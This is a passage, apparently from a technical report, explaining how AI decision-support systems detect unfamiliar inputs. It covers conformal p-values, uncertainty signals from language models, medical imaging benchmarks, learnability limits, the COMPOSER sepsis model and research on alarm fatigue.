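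A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect a different coin, because there are so many more mixed sequences that real tosses almost always produce one. Similarly, a plain picture can be more probable than any one detailed photograph and still be nothing like the training data.

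*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), which reported the effect, concluded that such probabilities alone cannot identify inputs that resemble the training data. The models seemed to have captured low-level statistics of the images more than their content. Other measures taken from the same models can still work, so the result counts only against using the raw probability.

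### Range and missing-data checks

The oldest kind of detector is a list of rules. For each field, a developer records the lowest and highest values in the training data and the usual share of missing entries, and the software flags anything outside those limits. The check takes well under a millisecond, and the software can show the nurse a clear reason for the flag, such as "temperature 98.6°C, expected 30 to 43". It would catch a mix-up of units or a failed sensor, including the black frames that the Mahalanobis distance missed. It would not flag the aircraft with an odd combination of speed and height, or the Seattle caller with a sore throat.

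Simple methods can work quite well on narrow tasks if their rules are more elaborate. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a filter that blocks the wrong kind of picture from reaching a model for diagnosing eye disease. The filter measures 39 properties, such as whether the bright area is round and the corners are dark, and passes them to a set of decision trees. It took 31 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while a deep network that performed about equally well took 183.

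However, loading took up most of the network's 183 milliseconds, and a monitor that runs all day would load it only once. Without loading, the network took 10 milliseconds and the filter took 16. Both were also trained on thousands of unsuitable images, including skin photographs and endoscopy pictures, and the outside test included these two kinds again. The near-perfect scores are therefore little evidence of how the filter would handle kinds of image it wasn't trained on.

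### From a score to a false-alarm rate

A hospital can't tell from a distance of 45 how often the flag will appear by mistake. Conformal anomaly detection converts any of these scores into a number that measures this. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes the standard method and provides software for it. COMPOSER, the sepsis system mentioned earlier, also uses conformal methods.

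The developer sets aside n familiar cases that played no part in training the detector. These are the calibration cases. The detector scores each of them, then scores the new case and counts how many calibration cases are at least as strange. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as strange as the new one) / (n + 1)

Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration cases, and 4 of them score at least as high as a new patient. The patient's p-value is then (1 + 4) / (999 + 1) = 0.005, or 0.5%. If the hospital flags every case with a p-value of 1% or less, it will flag this patient.

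The guarantee follows from ranking the scores. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 999 calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked from strangest to least strange. The p-value is 0.01 or less only if the new score is among the ten strangest, which has a 10 in 1,000, or 1%, chance of happening. Tied scores can only raise the p-value and make flags rarer. In general, the chance that a familiar case gets a p-value of α or less is at most α, whatever the detector or the distribution of the data.

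The added 1 in the formula stands for the new case itself and keeps p above zero. With 999 calibration cases, the smallest possible value is 0.001. With only 50, it is 1/51, or about 2%, so a hospital that set a 1% limit would never see a flag.

The argument fails if the new familiar cases don't resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. For example, a detector calibrated in summer may flag far more than 1% of ordinary patients during flu season.

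Even when the condition holds, the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that this may not satisfy a user who has only one such set. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% limit, the true rate at a particular hospital would usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The paper offers a stricter p-value that keeps the rate within the limit for, say, 95% of users, although it can catch fewer novel cases. The 1% is also an average over all familiar patients, so infants could be flagged far more often than other patients while the overall rate stayed at 1%.

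*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) deals with gradual change in signals such as readings from industrial equipment. The method gives more weight to past readings that resemble the present ones and keeps adjusting the weights. The bound on false alarms then becomes α plus a term that grows with the difference between past and present readings.

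This makes sense for equipment whose normal behaviour drifts, but it carries a risk in decision support because the calibration adapts to new conditions while the model that gives the advice may not. If a new disease spread slowly enough, the detector could come to treat it as normal before anyone had retrained the triage tool.

The guarantee also does not cover how many unfamiliar cases the detector catches. A detector that gave every patient a random score would satisfy it, but would be useless because it would flag 1% of familiar patients and 1% of unfamiliar ones. A useful detector must give higher scores to unfamiliar cases, and only tests can show whether it does. The p-value lets a hospital limit one of the two kinds of error, false alarms, in terms that the staff who handle the flags can understand.

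### Signals from language models

A language model that drafts an evacuation plan writes open-ended text rather than choosing from a fixed set of labels, and nobody can easily say what its training data left out. Developers therefore tend to measure how uncertain the model is about its answer, as a substitute for measuring how unfamiliar the situation is. The four main signals of uncertainty differ in speed and in how much access to the model they require.

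The first is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, or pieces of text. If the vendor reveals these probabilities, they are available as soon as the answer is. But they measure how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the content is right. For example, probability is split between "Use the north entrance" and "go in from the north side", so each phrase gets a lower score even when nearly all the model's likely answers name the north entrance. Restricting the model to a fixed list of answers removes that problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) adds that a common last stage of training, which uses human ratings, can make the probabilities less reliable.

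Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by asking the same question several times. The system groups the answers by meaning, works out the share p of answers in each group, and computes

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If all ten answers are the north entrance, H is 0. If five are the north entrance, three the south and two the loading bay, H is 1.03. Ten one-line answers can be generated in parallel within seconds. Ten full evacuation plans would take longer, and another model would have to identify which of them are equivalent. H also depends on how much randomness the developer allows, because with very little the answers will rarely differ.

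As with ensembles, a model's answers can all agree and still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues note that this can happen when the answers share the same bias or lack the same piece of evidence. A model asked ten times about the Seattle caller's sore throat and tiredness would probably call them minor every time.

A probe is a small formula that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, to predict whether the model's answer will be wrong. To train one, developers collect questions with known answers and record the activations h for each. The formula is often σ(w·h + b), where w and b are numbers adjusted during training and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A trained probe adds almost no time and can give a reading before the model starts writing. However, it requires access to the model's activations, which customers of commercial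 services generally lack. A probe trained on exam questions may also be unreliable where operators need it, such as on a damaged field report, because those inputs differ from its training data.

The simplest method is to prompt the model to state its confidence in its answer. This works with any model and takes a second or so, but the stated confidence is also generated text and may not reflect anything in the computation that produced the answer. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence can be too high on medical questions.

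Their own method starts from a fixed list of diagnoses. A language model writes imaginary case descriptions for each one, and the system measures how closely they resemble the real case. If the descriptions for one diagnosis match well, it gets most of the probability, but if none match, the probability should stay spread across the list. This spread comes closer to measuring novelty than the other signals do.

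Generating all that text for each patient is slow, so the team also trained a small network that imitates the result in 18 microseconds per case. But the approach needs a complete list of candidate answers, which a commander asking for a plan can't supply.

### Built in or separate

Top probability, energy, distances in the internal representation and probes all use numbers from inside the model that gives the advice, so they reflect how that model processes the input. If it processes night-time pictures of lorries in much the same way as daytime ones, a distance score may stay low, and the operator won't get a pointless flag. These methods are also fast, because the model has already done most of the computation. But they will usually miss any unfamiliar feature that the model itself doesn't register.

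A separate monitor, such as an autoencoder, a set of range checks or the eye-image filter, examines the same input independently of the model. It can detect radar emissions that the classifier learned to ignore. A hospital can add one to a product whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret, and can test or replace the monitor without changing the product. Because the monitor has no information about which oddities the model handles correctly, it is likely to flag more of the harmless ones. Someone also has to update it when the model changes. If the vendor retrains the triage tool on patients with a new disease and nobody updates the monitor, it will keep flagging patients whom the tool now handles well.

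The two kinds fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. A range check could reject broken data before the model runs, and a distance score could then check the rest. But if either can raise the flag, their false alarms add up. Two detectors with a 1% limit each could flag up to 2% of familiar cases, so a hospital that wants to stay at 1% would have to halve each limit.

Neither kind can detect what the input doesn't contain. Any monitor that receives only the Seattle call will rate it as ordinary, but one that also received the fire department's list of current incidents could link the call to a fire two streets away.

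## How well detection works in tests and in one hospital system

Researchers test a detector by checking whether its scores separate familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. They usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Many researchers also set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of familiar cases, then report the share of unfamiliar cases it misses. Papers call this share FPR95, but "miss rate" describes it better. Staff at a busy triage desk might not tolerate flags on 5% of ordinary patients, and a threshold that flagged fewer of them would miss more unfamiliar cases.

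### From easy tests to hard ones

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that the filter for eye photographs described earlier achieved an AUROC of 1.000 on 15,234 images from outside sources, with both the decision trees and the deep network. The test was easy because the filter only had to tell photographs of the retina from plainly unsuitable pictures. It would also accept a photograph showing a disease that the diagnostic model never learned, because that is still a good photograph of a retina.

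Kahya and colleagues made their test gradually harder. The familiar cases were slides of the two most common lung cancers. The unfamiliar ones included slides with a different chemical stain and slides of cancers from other organs.

| Unfamiliar slides | AUROC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Different stain | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| Brain cancer (glioblastoma) | 0.99 | 5% |
| Uterine cancer | 0.94 | 38% |
| Colon cancer | 0.99 | 6% |
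| Pancreatic cancer | 0.97 | 19% |
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 25% |

The detector missed far more uterine cancer slides than colon cancer slides, even though the researchers had classed uterine cancer as "far" from the familiar slides and colon cancer as "near". They classed colon cancer as near because its tumours share the gland-like structure of one of the lung cancers. Experts' judgement of how different two diseases are doesn't reliably predict how well a detector will separate them.

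The hardest test used only lung tissue. The detector's AUROC was about 0.97 on inflamed, scarred and otherwise non-cancerous tissue, but only 0.87 on rare lung cancers such as small-cell carcinoma. The next best method, the Mahalanobis distance, scored 0.80 on those cancers. A model that can only choose between two common cancers will misdiagnose every patient with a rare one, and when the detector misses a case, nothing warns the operator that the diagnosis is wrong.

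Detection is difficult partly because detectors respond to equipment as well as to disease. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on medical images from 14 collections, using three tasks: recognising dividing cells on tumour slides, naming instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery and spotting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. On the unfamiliar images most like the familiar ones, the top probability had an average AUROC of 0.53 and energy had 0.49, about the same as guessing. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.79 but missed about half of the unfamiliar images. The best detector by a clear margin, at 0.96, was a version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines measurements from many layers of the network instead of using only one near the end.

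Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the winner's score may be misleading. The early layers of a network respond to edges and colours, which change with the scanner and the laboratory, and most of the unfamiliar images came from different equipment. The winner did much worse on a set of slides that showed a different type of cell but came from the same scanner and institution as the training data. A hospital that bought it for its high average score might find that it mainly detects new scanners.

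The winner also had an advantage because it used samples of the unfamiliar images to learn how much weight to give each layer. The team tuned the other detectors' settings on such samples too, which makes the comparison fairer. But all the scores are probably higher than a hospital would get in practice, because it can't collect samples of future diseases in advance.

The top probability failed badly on the surgical videos. The model's average confidence was 79% when it labelled an instrument in familiar footage a "grasper", correctly or incorrectly, and 94% when it gave the same label to robotic instruments operating on pigs' kidneys. Detectors that relied on the model's output had an average AUROC of 0.34 on the robotic footage, which means they usually rated it as more familiar than footage that really was familiar. The same kind of detector tends to do comparatively well on everyday photographs,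 so a ranking of detectors in one field is a poor guide to their ranking in another.

Tests on written cases have been less demanding. Sharma and colleagues tested their method, which compares a real case with imaginary descriptions of each diagnosis, on patients with plausible complaints, such as migraine, that fell outside a list of six diagnoses. The entropy of the probabilities for six diagnoses is highest, at log₂ 6 or 2.58 bits, when all six are equally likely. For these patients, entropy was about 2.5 bits with the method, 1.0 to 2.1 bits with the language models' own probabilities, and 0.7 to 1.2 bits with the confidence the models stated in words.

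A wide spread is the right response to a patient who belongs in none of the six groups. But a familiar patient whose symptoms fit several diagnoses also produces one, and the entropies alone don't show how often a threshold would confuse the two. The result also comes from a slow version of the method, which takes 15 to 25 seconds per patient. The small network that takes 18 microseconds learned from a different version, whose entropy reached only 1.5 to 1.8 bits.

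### Spending doctors' time on the detector

Doctors could correct a weak detector as it runs. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that sends doctors at most 5% of incoming cases to diagnose. The system keeps a running estimate of the score that best divides familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, and picks cases just on the familiar side, where it is most likely to miss an unfamiliar case. It stores each diagnosed case as familiar if the model was trained on that diagnosis and as unfamiliar if it wasn't. When a later case resembles a stored one, the system adjusts the later case's score to match.

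On four collections of skin and tissue images, this cut the average miss rate of a leading detector from 73% to 60% and raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.82. The miss rate fell from 51% to 22% on bowel tissue, but only from 78% to 77% on breast tissue. When the system chose cases at random and made the same corrections, the average miss rate still fell to 63%, so picking the right cases to review accounted for only about 3 percentage points of the improvement.

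No physician took part in the experiment. Ye and colleagues used the labels that came with the images as the doctors' answers, so every answer was correct and available before the next case. In an emergency department, the right diagnosis may take days. The experiment also included many unfamiliar conditions. In one collection, 158 of the 198 skin conditions were new to the model. If only 100 of 10,000 patients had unfamiliar conditions, reviewing 500 patients at random would find about five of them. Choosing carefully which patients to review would matter more in that setting, but the system would still have few unfamiliar cases to learn from.

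### An early warning from patient records

Most of these tests use images, but the triage nurse's tool uses the numbers in a patient's record. In an early test on such data, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020, *Trust Issues*) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay, using one collection of records from Boston and another from hospitals across the United States. They then multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty device or a mistyped unit might. Most of the models made more confident predictions as the corruption grew. Detectors that relied on the models' uncertainty ended up doing much worse than guessing.

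This is unsurprising given the arithmetic. Suppose a model adds half of a reading to its raw score s for death, then converts the score to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A reading of 2 adds 1 to the score. If a fault multiplies that reading by 1,000, the reading becomes 2,000 and adds 1,000 to the score, so the model predicts a probability of death of almost exactly 100%. A check that the reading falls within a plausible range would catch the fault.

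Ulmer and colleagues also left whole groups of patients out of training, such as people with epilepsy or kidney failure, and checked whether the detectors flagged them as new. The detectors flagged newborns, but none reliably flagged the other groups. An autoencoder and a simpler statistical model of the records did less badly than the rest, and were best at telling the two collections apart. Some groups were very broad, including all women or all white patients, and missing such a group does harm only if the model also predicts badly for it.

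In later image benchmarks, scores based on uncertainty about the label also do badly on medical data. Scores based on the data or the model's internal representation of it do better, but remain weak on the hardest cases.

### Why no detector can promise to catch everything

Better methods might fix some of these failures, but Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that under certain conditions no method can learn to detect unfamiliar cases. They added that some of these conditions may not hold in practice.

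Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, set out when detection is possible and when it isn't. A detector learns only from familiar cases. In use, a fraction α of cases comes from a second distribution that it has never seen. Its overall error is

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

where R_in is the share of familiar cases it flags and R_out is the share of unfamiliar cases it misses. Detection is learnable if enough familiar examples bring R as close as anyone likes to the lowest value possible.

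Some error is unavoidable if the two distributions overlap, as they do for the Seattle caller with a sore throat. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that learning can fail even without overlap, because any finite set of examples is compatible with endless possibilities for the cases it leaves out. Suppose an aircraft flies slightly faster than any in the training data. It might be an ordinary aircraft that the data missed or a new kind of drone. The training data are the same in both situations, so the detector must give the same answer and will be wrong in one of them.

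Detection becomes possible with an assumption about how unfamiliar cases differ from familiar ones. Suppose every unfamiliar case lies further than some distance τ from every possible familiar one. Anything within τ of a training example must then be familiar, and the detector can flag everything else. It will never miss an unfamiliar case, and it will flag fewer familiar ones as the training examples cover more of the familiar region. The nearest-neighbour method described earlier works in much the same way. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, developers can work out in advance how many examples they need. Without a maximum, the method still succeeds eventually, but they can't predict how much data it will take. Garov and Chaudhuri found that detection is also learnable without this minimum distance, as long as the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and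 the probabilities in one of them change smoothly.

The theorems therefore rule out a general promise but allow a limited one. For example, a developer could promise to catch any aircraft whose readings differ from those of all familiar aircraft by more than a stated amount. An opponent could disguise an aircraft well enough to keep the difference below that amount. The same problem arises without deception when a rare lung cancer looks almost the same as a common one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on standard tests because the data have favourable properties, and a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar images would explain the perfect scores on eye photographs.

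### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Even where detection is possible, the usual methods may not be designed for it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that scores based on a model's labels measure whether it is unsure which label to choose, and that distances measure whether its internal representation of a case is unusual. A case can come from somewhere completely new even when the model is sure of the label and its internal representation looks ordinary.

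In one experiment, a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart was shown dogs. Training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so it represented the two almost identically. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.54.

They then asked how much a better formula could help. They trained a classifier on larger networks' representations of both the familiar and the unfamiliar pictures. A real detector could not be trained on the unfamiliar ones. Even so, with the largest network, which was trained on pictures from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect on the hardest test. The classifier could only draw straight boundaries, so a more flexible one might do somewhat better.

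Irrelevant details also weaken detection. The Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 0.10 on average when it used only the parts of the representation that best revealed a particular kind of unfamiliar picture, but this made the detector worse at finding other kinds. More training data doesn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, a signal similar to disagreement between models became less useful as the data grew, because models trained on plenty of data disagree little.

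Even a perfect description of familiar cases wouldn't guarantee the best detection, as one of their examples shows when put in medical terms. Suppose a blood test averages 0 in familiar patients and 2 in patients with a new disease, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A detector built on the exact distribution for familiar patients would flag readings far from 0 in either direction and get an AUROC of 0.86. A cruder detector that flagged only high readings would get 0.92, but nobody would have a reason to choose it without knowing that the disease raises the reading.

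Li and colleagues want new methods that estimate the probability that a case comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on what unfamiliar cases look like. Developers don't know this in advance, so they would have to make assumptions about it, which is the same difficulty that Garov and Chaudhuri describe.

The existing methods have a good defense, because where a case came from matters less to an operator than whether the model gets it wrong, as Guérin and colleagues pointed out about monitors. Li and colleagues report a failure that illustrates this. A language model had learned to judge, with 96% accuracy, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors based on the model's uncertainty failed to flag more than 95% of the sentence pairs from a second collection. But the second collection involves the same task and the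 same three possible answers, so if the model judges those pairs correctly, flagging them would only waste the operator's time.

The reply doesn't solve the problem with the dogs, because the network can only give a wrong answer and the detector still misses most of them. Li and colleagues accept that training on a wide range of categories generally improves detection. Their objection is therefore strongest against a detector that relies on the internal representation of a narrow model, such as an aircraft classifier with three labels, and weaker against a separate monitor.

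### How COMPOSER rejects unfamiliar patients

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model with a built-in detector for unfamiliar data. It works on the kind of data on which most detection methods failed in 2020. COMPOSER is designed to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. Every hour, it processes 40 items about each patient, including vital signs, laboratory results and age. If the patient's data look unfamiliar, it returns the label "indeterminate" instead of a risk score.

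The first stage gives less weight to old measurements. A reading taken δ hours ago has the weight

w = 2 (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−a²δ/24)))

where a is a number that the model learns for each kind of measurement. A fresh reading has a weight of 1. If a is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two. A network then compresses the weighted readings into a shorter list of numbers.

The second stage compares this list with two reference sets, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients, and calculates a conformal p-value for each. If both p-values are 5% or lower, the hour is indeterminate. Otherwise, a third stage calculates the risk of sepsis.

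Using two sets helps keep the model from rejecting septic patients as unfamiliar. Sepsis is uncommon, so a septic patient might look unusual compared with a sample of all patients, and the model could give no prediction for the people it is meant to identify. With a separate septic set, these patients only have to resemble other septic patients. The developers can also adjust each group's rejection rate separately.

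The developers left out of the sets any training examples that had too many missing values or on which the model had made large errors, and they chose the cut-offs to miss as little sepsis as possible. "Indeterminate" therefore means something like "unlike the cases this model handles well", which is closer to predicting errors than to measuring novelty. The screening also removes the usual guarantee on a p-value. If the non-septic set were a fair sample, COMPOSER would reject at most about 5% of ordinary hours, but it rejected several times that share.

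The team trained and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients from the University of California San Diego and Emory University. All the training data came from San Diego. The team compared COMPOSER with a simpler neural network that had the same number of inputs.

| | Intensive care | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Non-septic hours labelled indeterminate | 24.6–27.8% | 13.6–16.1% |
| Septic hours labelled indeterminate | 12.4–13.9% | 6.5–9.9% |
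| False sepsis alerts per patient-hour at Emory: COMPOSER | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| False sepsis alerts per patient-hour at Emory: simpler network | 0.296 | 0.172 |

In a 20-bed intensive care unit, these rates amount to roughly one false alert an hour with COMPOSER and six with the simpler network. COMPOSER also produced fewer false alerts (0.029 per patient-hour) than Epic's commercial sepsis model (0.132), which was then running in San Diego's intensive care units. In a typical group of patients, COMPOSER rejected every septic hour for only 1.1% of those with sepsis.

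### What the comparison leaves open

Shashikumar and colleagues credit the label with a large reduction in false alerts. But the simpler network in their comparison also lacks the stage that discounts old readings, so either difference could be responsible.

In intensive care at Emory, COMPOSER produced about 25 fewer false alerts per 100 patient-hours and rejected roughly 26 of every 100 non-septic hours. In the emergency department, it produced about 13 fewer false alerts and rejected 15 hours. In both settings, rejecting those hours could explain the whole reduction only if nearly every one would otherwise have brought a false alert, so the other design changes probably caused part of the reduction.

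COMPOSER's accuracy figures seem to leave out the hours it rejected. The hours in its results add up to 4.9 million, but the team reports more than 6 million in total. Leaving out difficult cases would make COMPOSER look better than a model that has to answer all of them.

Two of the paper's figures for the simpler network in intensive care at Emory also appear to conflict. The paper reports that 23% of the network's alerts were correct, close to COMPOSER's 24%, but the network also produced about 30 false alerts per 100 hours. Only about 3% of hours were septic, so at that rate at most 9% of its alerts could have been correct. The team must have counted alerts differently for the two figures.

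More fundamentally, none of these numbers measure how many unfamiliar patients COMPOSER catches. Nobody had sorted the patients into familiar and unfamiliar, so there was nothing to check the label against. The most recent records are from February 2020, just before COVID-19 would have provided a natural test.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

San Diego later introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where it sent alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares the 705 days before the launch with the 145 days after it, covering 6,217 adults with sepsis. The researchers used the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER. By that estimate, the in-hospital death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), from about 11% to 9%, a relative reduction of 17%. The rate at which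 staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments rose by 5 percentage points.

This study is better evidence than any benchmark that a system containing a detector can help patients, but it doesn't show that the "indeterminate" label contributed. It compared care with and without COMPOSER, so the alerts about recognisable cases may account for the whole benefit. Other differences between the two periods may also have affected the results. The earlier period included the COVID-19 surges of early 2021 and early 2022, while the later one ran only from December 2022 to April 2023, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. To isolate the label's effect, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients or shifts to COMPOSER with or without the label.

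It is also "not readily obvious", as Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge, how users should treat a patient labeled indeterminate differently from one with a low risk score. A system abstains when it withholds a prediction, and it defers when it also tells the operator to decide without the model. If an indeterminate result produces no alert, COMPOSER abstains without deferring, and the nurse may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

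The team suggests splitting the label by cause. A label for missing results, for example, would prompt the nurse to order more laboratory tests. They also suggest tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month, since a rise could be a sign to maintainers that the model needs adjusting to its current patients.

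## How many flags operators can use

A novelty flag takes up an operator's attention, so a detector has to be judged partly by how many flags it raises and what share are true. In intensive care, COMPOSER withheld its risk score for about a quarter of the hours in which patients did not have sepsis. If it had sent a message for each of those hours, a nurse with two patients would have received one about every two hours.

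### Why most flags are false

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, and 10 of them are unlike any in the triage tool's training data. A sensitive detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar patients and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These rates are realistic, since Kahya and colleagues' slide detector caught 81% of pancreatic cancers when it flagged 5% of familiar slides. A strict detector catches 50% of the unfamiliar patients and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

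| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 8 | 5 |
| False flags | about 50 | about 5 |
| Share of flags that are true | 14% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar patients missed | 2 | 5 |

Most of the sensitive detector's flags are false because familiar patients outnumber unfamiliar ones by 99 to 1, and 5% of a large group is more than 80% of a tiny one. In general, the share of flags that are true is

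πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, h is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of familiar cases that it flags. For half the flags to be true when π is 1%, h has to be 99 times as large as f. If only one patient in 1,000 were unfamiliar, even a detector that caught every such patient would have to keep f down to about 0.1%. The 1% limit used earlier to illustrate conformal p-values would then give ten false flags for each true one.

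A nurse who saw 50 patients a shift would get about three flags a shift from the sensitive detector, with a true one every two or three shifts. That is not many flags, but the nurse would get six false ones for each true one. The strict detector would produce a flag every other shift and a true one every fourth shift.

Operators who check a flag would also often find nothing wrong with the tool's advice. If the tool errs on half of unfamiliar patients and 5% of familiar ones, as in the earlier example, only about 11% of the sensitive detector's flags would mark wrong recommendations, compared with about 28% of the strict detector's.

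### When a flag is worth raising

A flag that is probably false can still be worth raising if missing an unfamiliar case would be bad enough. Let p be the probability that a case is unfamiliar, b the benefit of a true flag compared with silence, and c the cost of a false one. On average, raising the flag gains pb and loses (1 − p)c. It is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the loss, which means when

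p > c / (c + b)

If a true flag does 20 times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If the good and harm are equal, it is 50%. If the operator could do nothing differently, the benefit b is zero and no flag is worth raising.

The rule applies to each case separately. Overall, 14% of the sensitive detector's flags are true, but they cover both very strange patients and borderline ones, whose probability of being unfamiliar might be 2%. If the threshold is 5%, a hospital should drop the borderline flags even though the overall rate is above the threshold.

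A conformal p-value can't be used as p. A p-value of 0.5% for a patient means that about one familiar patient in 200 would look at least as strange. If fewer than one patient in 200 is unfamiliar, this patient is probably familiar. To calculate p from the p-value, developers need to estimate how often unfamiliar cases occur, and they can only guess for events that haven't happened yet.

False alarms do more harm as workload rises. Two minutes spent checking a flag do little harm on a quiet night, but with 20 people in the waiting room they delay all 20, and one of them may be getting worse. If c, the harm from a false alarm, rises fivefold while b stays the same, the threshold in the example goes from 5% to 20%. A detector with a fixed threshold will therefore raise too many flags when the department is busy.

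Having the software raise fewer flags simply because the queue is longer would be risky, though. A chemical release or a new disease may have caused the long queue, and each patient's condition is then more likely to be unfamiliar to the software. A busy department needs stronger evidence to justify each flag, but such an event also strengthens the evidence.

### What false alarms do to people

A false alarm can also change how operators respond to the next alarm. Alarm researchers, following Joachim Meyer, distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on without checking when it is silent). In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed events should reduce reliance.

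Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of 80 half-minute trials, the gauge left its safe range (a "failure") and the student had to press a key. One group had no help, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alarm never sounded in a normal trial but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

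Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect alarm. They still reported 93% of the failures, so they were apparently checking the gauge before they answered. But they agreed with 35% of the false alarms, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm. They also did worse at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, even though the gauge was always normal when this alarm was silent. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. Misses reduced only reliance, and students whose alarm missed most failures responded as fast as anyone when it sounded.

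In the group with false alarms, 40 of 72 alarms were true, which is discouraging because the strict detector's share is slightly lower. But the groups had only about eight students each, and a person could check the gauge in a second or two. An alarm also loses much of its benefit if a student has to stop and check it, whereas a novelty flag is meant to make a nurse stop and check. The harm to the joystick task is more worrying for novelty flags, because it suggests that false ones could damage an operator's other work.

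The students also learned at the end of every trial whether they had been right. In an emergency department, a false flag soon becomes obvious, but staff may never discover that the detector missed an unfamiliar patient. Nurses might therefore learn to distrust the flags but still trust the detector when it raises none.

The cry-wolf effect, in which people respond slowly or not at all after many false alarms, is common but not universal. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often acted on alarms without checking when more of the alarms were true. In Schuler's own experiment, with 125 participants, people adjusted to alarms and to silence separately, without the spillover that Dixon and colleagues had seen. Drivers in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) ignored warnings whether or not the system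 was reliable, and the paper cites simulator studies in which the rate of false alarms made little difference to compliance.

Distrust of one device may also spread to others. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges whose alarms differed in reliability, and found that participants formed a single impression of the whole system. So a poor novelty detector might lower a nurse's trust in a good triage tool.

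### A minimum accuracy

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid does more harm than good when its accuracy falls below about 70%. Later experiments suggest that this threshold is less fixed. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, an aid that was right 60% of the time did not improve people's judgments, while aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time did, although people underused them. Alarms that were right only 69% of the time, and erred only by missing events, have still helped people monitor a system, but they required more effort and worsened performance on another task. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, add that people's dependence on an aid may vary with how obvious its errors are.

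A hospital choosing a novelty detector would learn more from the share of flags that are true and the number of flags per shift than from overall accuracy, which is the wrong measure for rare events. The sensitive detector is right about 95% of the 1,000 patients, far above 70%, yet six out of seven of its flags are false. A detector that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. In the student experiment, the two faulty alarms were both right in 60% of trials but affected people differently.

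### Alarms and alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have long experience with alarms that are mostly false. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm from the monitors on 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

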